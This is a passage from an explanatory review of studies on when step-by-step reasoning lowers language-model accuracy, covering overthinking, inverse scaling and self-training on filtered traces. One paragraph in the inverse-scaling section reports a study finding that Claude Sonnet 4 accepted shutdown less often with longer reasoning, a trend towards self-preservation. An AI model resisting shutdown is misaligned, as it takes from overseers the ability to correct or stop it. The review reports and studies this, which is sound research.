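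*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* gives two explanations Schooler proposed for why describing a face can make it harder to recognise. Describing the face may create a second, less accurate record of it, which interferes with the visual memory. Or it may shift attention from the whole face to separate details, such as the nose or the hairline, which are a poor guide to recognising it.

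Thirty-one laboratories have since repeated the experiment. In the first round, because of an error in the protocol, people described the robber straight after the video, before a filler task instead of after it (Zwaan, 2014). They were only 4 percentage points less likely than the control group to identify him. In a second round, with the 20-minute delay restored, the difference was 16 points, compared with 25 in the original (*Registered Replication Report*, 2014). The effect is therefore real, but probably smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing.

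The effect also appears with other materials. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found that describing a culprit led to fewer correct identifications in both age groups. Nearly all earlier studies had used only lineups that included the culprit, so a fall in correct identifications in those studies could partly mean that witnesses had become more reluctant to pick anyone.

For the model version, Liu and colleagues made 500 sets of computer-generated faces. A model saw one face and had to find the same person among five faces that all fitted the same description of age, sex, race, eye colour and hair.

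| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

Guessing would score 20%. The weaker models fell below that because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so we can learn little from their losses. The other four losses are statistically significant. GPT-4o's score also fell with reasoning, from 72% to 62%, on an easier test in which it only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person.

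The cause can't be quite the same as in people. The witnesses had to remember a face, but the models had the original picture in their input the whole time, so describing it could not have damaged their memory of it. Schooler's second explanation fits better. In one trace, GPT-4o picked the wrong person because the ears and hairstyle matched.

### Categories with exceptions

People who have to explain why things belong to a category tend to look for a simple rule. This helps when a simple rule works. But in 2013, Williams and colleagues found that when the rule had exceptions, people who gave explanations learned more slowly and made more errors.

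Liu and colleagues gave models lists of ten vehicles to sort into classes A and B. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives in jungles or on glaciers, indicated the right class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate and three irrelevant features. The researchers told the model the right answer after each guess, and repeated the list until the model got all ten right in a single pass or had gone through it 15 times.

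GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first, an increase of 331%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight right answers out of ten, the same score as following the simple rule and ignoring the exceptions.

Reasoning helped on the first pass, since a general rule is useful for vehicles the model hasn't seen before. From the second pass on, the conversation already contained the right answer for each licence plate, so the model only had to look it up.

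The prompt made a large difference here. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen that plate before, the model sorted every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. So reasoning didn't prevent the model from using the better strategy, but the researchers had to tell it which strategy to use.

### Three tasks where the harm did not carry over

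People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. One such pair is "If the alarm rings, then it is always the case that Sam wakes up" and "The alarm rings, but it is not the case that Sam wakes up". On one set of these questions, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 62.7% to 58.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the models having learned from text full of logical puzzles, whereas the people in the original experiment had no training in logic. GPT-4o and Llama were also close to guessing without reasoning, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

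In the spatial task, one drinking glass is partly filled and another, of a different shape, is empty. The problem is to work out how much water the empty glass needs for both to start spilling at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Five models chose among four water levels and got 35–42% right when answering directly and 31–40% after reasoning, with no significant difference for any model. The suggested explanation is that models have no experience of movement, so they have no better method that reasoning in words could replace. With only 100 problems, though, the test could easily have missed a modest loss in accuracy.

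In the last task, models chose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. When the best apartment was only slightly better than the next, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47% to 45%. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 42% to 6%, mainly because it often failed to give an answer. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't hurt models here because they can reread the statements, whereas people in the original experiment saw each one for four seconds. But the human finding comes from Dijksterhuis's research on unconscious thought, which did not hold up in a larger experiment, so a simpler possibility is that people and models do not differ on this task.

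### How well human failures predict model failures

Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of written reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the survey, and none had as large an average loss from reasoning as their own 50. They conclude that looking at where people fail is an efficient way to find tasks where reasoning harms models.

Treating the 50 results as independent probably overstates the evidence, because they come from only six kinds of task and many of the same models. In the three tasks where reasoning did harm, 17 of the 18 comparisons show a loss, counting slower learning as a loss, compared with 13 of 32 in the other three. The evidence is closer to finding harm in three of six tasks than to 50 separate confirmations. The researchers also changed each task to suit models, and they acknowledge that these changes might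 have removed the harm in the other three.

The tasks where thinking hurts people still seem useful for deciding what to test in models. But the same outcome can have different causes in people and models, as with the faces, so a developer would need to test a model on a task before deciding whether it should learn from its reasoned answers.

### Newer models

All these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks on their successors. Newer experiments on related tasks have had mixed results.

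Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed eight models short records of games such as chess and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On unusual hidden rules, such as a chess piece that moves straight and then one square diagonally, the four reasoning models did worse than the other four. For one such rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, and the reasoning models scored below 25%. This resembles the vehicle task but has the same weakness as the o1-preview comparison, because the answers with and without reasoning came from different models. The DeepSeek-R1 version tested, for example, was far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

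In the closest current study, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Chenhao Zhang (2026) asked 15 open models and six frontier models questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In a main test of 2,850 questions, written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it for one. Much of the loss came from artificial scenes in which the front shape was always the larger one. Without those scenes, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

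Zhang then tested whether the models still used a photograph after writing about it. The test used 151 photographs and questions about which object was on the left or right, so mirroring a photograph reversed the correct answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer always depends on the photograph and 0 means it never does, seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly. When Zhang mirrored the photograph but left a model's earlier reasoning in place, the average was 3.4. The models were answering from their own text, even though the photograph was still in the input.

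Reasoning therefore helps such a model only if what it writes is more accurate than its direct answer. On a test designed to make misleading visual cues useless, InternVL3.5-38B started at 64.2% and gained 11.6 points, while Qwen3-VL-32B started at 96.3% and lost 6.0.

Written reasoning did not significantly harm any of the six frontier models. On the hardest pictures, the scores were:

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
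|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% |

However, these models often use hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for a direct answer, so the table mostly compares hidden plus visible reasoning with hidden reasoning alone. Zhang could turn hidden reasoning off completely for two of the models. Compared with no reasoning at all, hidden reasoning made Qwen3.8-Max significantly worse at telling which shape was in front, but it made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash significantly better.

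Even a frontier model may fail to correct its own description of a picture. When Zhang swapped the picture but kept the model's text, Claude Opus 5.5 usually detected the change and followed the new picture. But it had described the original picture wrongly on 17 questions, and when it was given that picture again with its description, it mostly repeated the mistake.

Step-by-step reasoning can do much better on tasks that suit it, such as logic questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the same models with thinking on and off, using 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. With thinking on, GPT-5 gained 38 right answers and lost 3, and Claude Opus 4 gained 33 and lost 7. GPT-5's repair rate was therefore about 81% and its break rate 0.3%, so thinking helped even though the model already scored 95.5% without it. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4's gain came from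 the logic questions, and its reading comprehension score barely changed.

The effect of extended thinking on everyday reasoning varies with the kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helped models grasp what a speaker meant but hurt them on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *CCTU* (2026), a test of software tool use under complicated restrictions, found that most models improved with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking adjusted a failed search and found the answer, but with thinking it changed several settings at once and never found a working combination.

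### Following instructions

Reasoning can also lower a model's score without making its judgment worse. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), prompting models to reason made 11 of 13 less likely to produce a validly formatted answer on the hardest questions. Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The researchers think the reasoning used up the limited space for the answer, which a developer could fix by allowing more space.

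Reasoning first can also make models worse at following instructions about what they write. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Thirteen of 14 models met fewer requirements when they reasoned first. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, scoring 90.6% in its ordinary mode and 90.2% in its thinking mode. On a second set of 1,150 more complicated instructions, every model did worse after reasoning, though some by very little.

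Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning often helped with formatting and with odd demands about words, such as using the letter q six times. It did harm when the model focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful extra that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. After reasoning, the models' internal calculations also gave less weight to the words stating the requirements while the answer was being written. This fits the explanation that the models lose track of the requirements, but the lower weight could accompany the failures without causing them. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) suggests that a long trace puts more distance between the instruction and the answer, which makes the instruction easier to overlook.

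The most consistent remedy was to reason only when it was likely to help. Li and colleagues trained a separate program to decide this for each prompt, which brought Llama 3 8B back up from 59.0% to 69.7%. When the model decided for itself, its score stayed at 59.0%. But on the more complicated instructions, most models recovered most of the loss by deciding for themselves. A program can check requirements like these, so a developer can generate both a direct and a reasoned answer and train on whichever meets more of them, without relying on either way of deciding.

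## Longer reasoning traces: when a model thinks past the right answer

Comparing a reasoned answer with a direct one shows only the total effect of the reasoning. A trace can reach the right answer halfway through and lose it by the end, and a model trained on the final answer would then learn the wrong one. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Estimates of how often overthinking turns a right answer into a wrong one range from a few per cent of traces to a third, and much of the difference comes from how researchers measure it.

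### Measuring the effect of length

The simplest method is to sample many traces and compare the long ones with the short ones. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *When More Thinking Hurts*, using 560 answers from DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model. Accuracy was 71.9% for answers with traces under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 44.7% for those with traces over 12,000.

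This comparison is misleading because hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so long traces would be less accurate even if extra reasoning did no harm. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better when set to reason more, but still wrote longer traces on the questions they got wrong.

Comparing several traces for the same question controls for difficulty. But a trace may still be long because the model made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to recover. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer usually was too.

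Researchers can also control the length directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which a program stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. To end the reasoning early, the program inserts the end marker and asks for an answer. Forcing can make a model produce text it would never have written on its own. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a few extra rounds of thinking raised accuracy but too many made the model repeat itself in loops.

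A third method is to cut a finished trace at several points and ask the model for its answer at each one. This shows changes within a single trace, though an answer given mid-thought may reflect a passing doubt. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) inserted a false correction at 90 points where a model had already reached the right answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as the 94.4% it scored without the false correction.

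Cut traces can still mislead if researchers average over only the traces that are still running. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin therefore split the change in accuracy into two parts:

total change = change in the remaining traces' own answers + effect of other traces finishing

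When a small model with 1.5 billion parameters was tested on competition mathematics, accuracy among its unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The answers in those traces improved by 8.5 points, but traces that finished, most of them correct, left the group and lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 4.4 points because a 20.0-point gain from improved answers was outweighed by a 24.4-point loss from finished traces leaving. The same pattern appeared in four more models wherever accuracy among unfinished traces fell.

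### Answer changes by budget and difficulty

The main experiment in *When More Thinking Hurts* avoids this problem because the models answered every question at every reasoning length. Zhou, Ling and colleagues used budget forcing to give two models, R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The questions included 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students.

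| Tokens of reasoning | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The early gains are large, but the fall at the end is very small. R1-32B's loss of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the same model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

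Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often R1-32B's answers changed on the AIME problems. They report 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. From 12,000 tokens on, they report 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

These counts can't be correct if, as the paper describes, each of the 60 problems was run once. The two kinds of change must alternate on any one problem, so their numbers can differ by at most one per problem, or 60 in total. The reported totals differ by 111. The later counts also imply a net loss of 55 right answers, while the accuracy table shows a loss of about half a problem. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how often extra reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one.

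The results by difficulty are more plausible. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. The repair and break formula predicts this, since a model gets most easy problems right early.

The researchers also read 80 traces in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused.

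### Wasteful and harmful continuation

Most reasoning after the right answer only wastes computation. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate this from harmful continuation, in which a trace reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They split each trace at its line breaks, had the model answer before any reasoning and after each piece, and found the earliest point at which its answer was right.

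They tested five models on six sets of questions about pictures, and two models on text-only questions. Some of the results were:

| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, diagrams (AI2D) | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
| R1-VL, mathematics with pictures (MathVerse) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3, science (GPQA) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
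| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, science (GPQA) | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point but did not end with it. For Qwen3 on the AIME, this is a third of the questions. Reasoning also corrected the model's answers on at least another third, since accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.3%.

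A developer couldn't achieve the score in the last column, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the answer. The column also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses independently and at random among four options at ten points in its trace. At least one guess will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94), but the final guess will be right only 25% of the time. By this measure, reasoning would have harmed 69% of the model's answers, even though they were all random guesses.

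Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet they found harmful continuation about twice as often on questions without options. This is evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, but questions without options may also be harder or lead to longer traces, which contain more points to check. On the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess will rarely succeed, but a model could still try the right number as one of several candidates without a good reason to prefer it.

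They also tried stopping once the model's answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

Another model classified the error in 4,842 harmful traces. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any combination of model and question set. More often, models misread the picture or drew conclusions that didn't follow. One model was asked what would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the right answer, krill, then switched to herring, even though it had written that herring would increase.

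Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each point where they cut the reasoning short. Across six models, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9.0 points below that peak. The loss was 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 on GPQA.

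Choosing the peak after seeing the results still exaggerates the loss. Suppose a trace's answers are right half the time wherever it is cut. With 16 answers at each of 20 cuts, the best cut will score about 73% on average by chance, so accuracy will seem to fall by 23 points. This effect is strongest when answers are uncertain and nearly disappears when a model is almost always right, which may partly explain why the losses were larger on GPQA than on MATH-500. When Guan and colleagues applied one length limit to all 16 traces of each question, even the best limits gained only about 4 points over full reasoning.

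Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and selected the first regular checkpoint where each had the right answer, whether or not the trace ended correctly. They then had the model continue four times from each checkpoint. It lost the right answer in 3.6% of these continuations, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 5.2%. At 348 of the checkpoints, all four continuations kept the right answer.

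This is the best estimate of the harm, although it comes from one small model and one kind of mathematics. It fits with the small loss Guan and colleagues found on MATH-500. Even if someone with the answer key had stopped every trace at its best checkpoint, accuracy would have risen by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion one. The figures for science questions and pictures may be higher partly because reasoning really is less stable there, but nobody has repeated this test on them.

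### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to expose particular weaknesses. In one set of tests, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In another, they let the model choose how much to reason, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length.

Models can become distracted by irrelevant details when they reason for longer. Researchers tested this by telling models that they had an apple and an orange, adding irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asking how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but as its traces grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with irrelevant mathematics and about 80% with irrelevant code. When DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to reason on questions with five mathematical distractions, it was right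 about 70% of the time in its shortest traces and about 30% in its longest.

Models can also overfit to the framing of a question, which means they respond to how familiar it looks instead of to its content. One prompt opens like the birthday paradox, a puzzle about people in a room who share a birthday, but the question is only how many rooms there are. Models began working through the solution to the paradox. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

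The third weakness is a drift towards spurious features, meaning details that seem relevant but predict little. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. This resembles how people who analyse their reasons can settle on whatever sounds plausible. Showing the model a few students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

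On logic puzzles with many linked clues, models often tested every possibility and doubted sound deductions in their longest traces. Losses in accuracy were clearer when models chose their own length than when the researchers requested a specific length. But the models may have written more because they were already stuck, so length may not have caused some of these losses.

Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no answer key. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with much more, whereas o3's rate rose slightly from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent trend towards self-preservation, and it often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

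Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make models fail, so the results don't show how common the failures are. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. But irrelevant material is common in practice, for example when a search returns the wrong documents. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added misleading passages to four existing tests. Longer traces were less accurate on all four, including two where longer traces had been more accurate before the passages were added.

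*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one explanation for why accuracy might rise with length and then fall. Breaking a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to make an error. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a 50-step trace is error-free 61% of the time and a 200-step trace only 13% of the time. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal calculations often indicate whether its answer is right, but that the model doesn't reliably use this information to stop.

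### What extra reasoning adds

Reasoning usually helps a little even after a model has found a candidate answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems. When the models reconsidered an answer, they confirmed it more than 90% of the time. Reasoning after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 17 to 48% of the tokens.

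Newer models can gain more from further checking on other tasks. On Chinese picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong. At those rates, further checking would improve accuracy for any model whose first answers were right less than about 79% of the time.

Users can choose how much effort many current models spend on reasoning. Three sets of tests compare low and high settings. *CaveBench* (2026) tests models on questions about physical devices shown in pictures, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) on tasks that require close inspection of images, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) on identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence.

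| Task | Model | Lowest setting tested | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical devices | Sol (OpenAI) | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Physical devices | Gemini (Google) | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Inspecting images | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Word meanings | Grok 4.3 | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% | 84.3% |

More effort usually helped, but sometimes the gain was tiny or the cost was high. GPT-5.5 gained 8 points on images at nearly a hundred times the cost per question, and spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The models were failing to extract the right details from the pictures, which longer reasoning doesn't fix. Even within one test, Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on pendulum questions and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in transparent materials, though each figure comes from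 only ten runs.

In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in AI agents that run experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning effort. Google's Gemma, Meta's Muse and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. So the ability to use extra reasoning well differs between models and has improved in at least one family.

A late error does less damage in mathematics when a proof checker is available, because the developer can keep the first proof that passes and ignore whatever the model writes afterwards.

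### One long trace or several short ones

A developer can use a fixed budget to generate one long reasoning trace or several short ones. In the first approach, called sequential computation, later reasoning builds on earlier reasoning. In the second, called parallel computation, the model makes separate attempts, and a rule such as majority voting determines the answer.

On AIME, a single 4,000-token trace from R1-32B was right 46.5% of the time, and a 12,000-token trace 55.8%. Three of the short traces use about as many tokens as one long one, so voting over them would have to add more than 9 points to beat the long trace, which it can't do if they mostly share the same mistakes.

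Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared the two approaches with equal compute, using five open models and three sets of reasoning problems. Building on earlier attempts beat voting over separate ones in 95.6% of the combinations they tried. This doesn't show that forced continuation is safe, because their method has the model refine earlier attempts, whereas forced continuation repeatedly adds "Wait" to a single trace.

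*The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) describes a method that runs several attempts in parallel, takes the answer from whichever finishes first and stops the rest. It matched or beat majority voting while using less computation. The method makes sense if wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones on the same question, and it can work even if the extra length didn't cause the errors.

Metel and colleagues applied a similar idea within one trace. The model keeps reconsidering, but it can refer back only to the question, its first line of thought and its shortest reconsideration so far. This made accuracy higher and steadier than it was with ordinary budget forcing. Some of the harm from forced reasoning may therefore come from accumulated earlier text, which a developer can remove without limiting how long the model thinks.

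Voting over successive answers from one trace works less well, because those answers aren't separate attempts. When Zhou, Rong and Lin tried it, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 71.8% for the smaller model and from 77.5% to 65.0% for the larger one.

### Long traces as training targets

Training a model on the end of every long trace also teaches it the errors it made late in its reasoning. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's repeated runs, 3.4% of traces had the right answer early and a wrong one at the end. At that rate, 10,000 traces would include about 340 such wrong targets. A developer can discard them with an answer key but can't tell them from the other answers without one.

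Sampling more traces won't reliably remove these errors, because they recur on the same problems. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the cases. On five problems, the model lost the right answer in at least five of eight attempts, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer or none.

Cutting every trace short would prevent some late errors but also lose late corrections. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Zhou, Rong and Lin tried 44 stopping rules that don't need an answer key. None improved the smaller model's accuracy while saving computation.

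The text after the right answer can also be useful for training, even when it doesn't change the answer. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, almost entirely because their first answers were better. The researchers suggest that the extra text helped because it contained more ways of solving each problem. But they had used an answer key to keep only traces that ended correctly, so their result supports training on long traces only if they have been checked this way.

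## Training on reasoning and revisions checked against known answers

With an answer key, developers can sample a model's reasoning traces, discard those that end in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. Each remaining trace ends in a later judgment that has passed an external check. But the key covers only the final answer, so traces with unsound reasoning can still pass. Training on correct answers also doesn't always make the model more accurate.

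### The basic loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran the loop on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and discards the traces that end in a wrong one.
3. The developers fine-tune the original model on the traces that are left.
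4. The tuned model writes the traces for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. The model learns to reason in ways that more often end in the right answer. It still reasons before it answers, unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which partly learned to do without the slow step.

| Test | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained to answer directly | Trained on its own checked reasoning |
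|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (five options) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| School maths problems | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The model that answered directly learned from the same answer key, so learning the reasoning as well made a difference. However, the model that learned the reasoning still got nine out of ten maths problems wrong after 36 rounds.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many varied attempts at each question, whereas STaR used one. They tested their version, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models with competition mathematics and programming problems. Models trained on their own checked solutions improved more than models trained on solutions written by people. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to a few thousand training problems.

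A later comparison shows how quickly the gains shrink. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran both methods on three small Qwen2.5 models, using medical exam questions and school maths. The average accuracy was:

| Rounds of training | One attempt per question (STaR) | Ten attempts per question (ReST-EM) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.45% | 62.45% |
| 1 | 64.31% | 67.15% |
| 2 | 65.06% | 69.02% |
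| 3 | 64.82% | 69.73% |

With ten attempts, the models gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

Some models got worse even though they trained only on traces that ended in the right answer. After one round of STaR, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 64.6% to 59.6%. These models had first learned to reason from 1,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so adding their own traces may have diluted those better examples.

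### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by luck, and the filter will keep its reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on a share s of questions and guesses among k options on the rest. The share of kept traces that rest on a guess is

((1 − s)/k) / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a model solves 40% of questions by sound reasoning and guesses at random on the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 23% of the traces that reach the correct answer if each question has five options, and 43% if the questions are yes-no. If the model solves 10% by sound reasoning, the share is 64% even with five options. Lucky traces are therefore most common when the model is weak and the questions have few possible answers.

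Zelikman and colleagues found many such traces in the everyday-knowledge test. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have some property, stated that its chosen option had that property, and concluded that it was right, without explaining why the option had the property. Still, the filter seems to have improved the reasoning somewhat. In a small survey, people were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanations above the untrained model's on questions both models had answered correctly.

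Zelikman and colleagues found that more varied sampling made GPT-J worse, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues, however, relied on varied sampling with PaLM 2 and did well. The formula suggests that the results differed because PaLM 2 was a stronger model, so more of its right answers probably came from sound reasoning.

### Questions the model never solves

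The filter also skews the training data towards questions the model can already answer. If the model attempts each question ten times, a question it solves 90% of the time contributes nine usable traces on average, while one it solves 10% of the time contributes one. Questions it never solves contribute none. In the STaR experiment on school maths, only 25% of the training questions contributed any traces.

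Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the answer unaided. This raised accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on school maths only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Singh and colleagues dropped the technique after early tests because it greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

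Zhong and colleagues instead recover useful reasoning from failed attempts. Their program finds the first point in each failed trace where the model states the correct answer, cuts everything after it, and has the model give a final answer from there. For nearly 70% of the medical questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts, at least one trace stated the correct answer before the model changed it. Other researchers found the same harmful late changes in long traces. The method also discards correct traces that repeat themselves, which it detects by measuring how much the model's internal representations vary over the trace.

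Zhong and colleagues tested each part separately on the smallest model, after one round of training:

| Training data | Medical questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's 1,000 traces only | 38.10% | 63.99% |
| Plus the model's own correct traces (ReST-EM) | 41.63% | 69.75% |
| ReST-EM, plus traces written with the answer as a guide | 41.63% | 69.29% |
| ReST-EM, plus recovered traces | 44.46% | 70.74% |
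| ReST-EM, minus repetitive traces | 42.66% | 71.34% |
| Both changes | 45.33% | 71.72% |

Recovering failed traces helped most on the medical questions, where the model failed more often. The other differences are small, since one point on the medical test is about 13 questions. Giving the model the answer as a guide did not help, which fits Singh and colleagues' experience.

The method needs both an answer key and another model's traces to start from, although the abstract describes it as self-improvement "without external supervision". It also makes lucky answers more likely, since a model that considers all four options may state the right one without a good reason. The remaining 30% or so of the hardest questions still contribute nothing.

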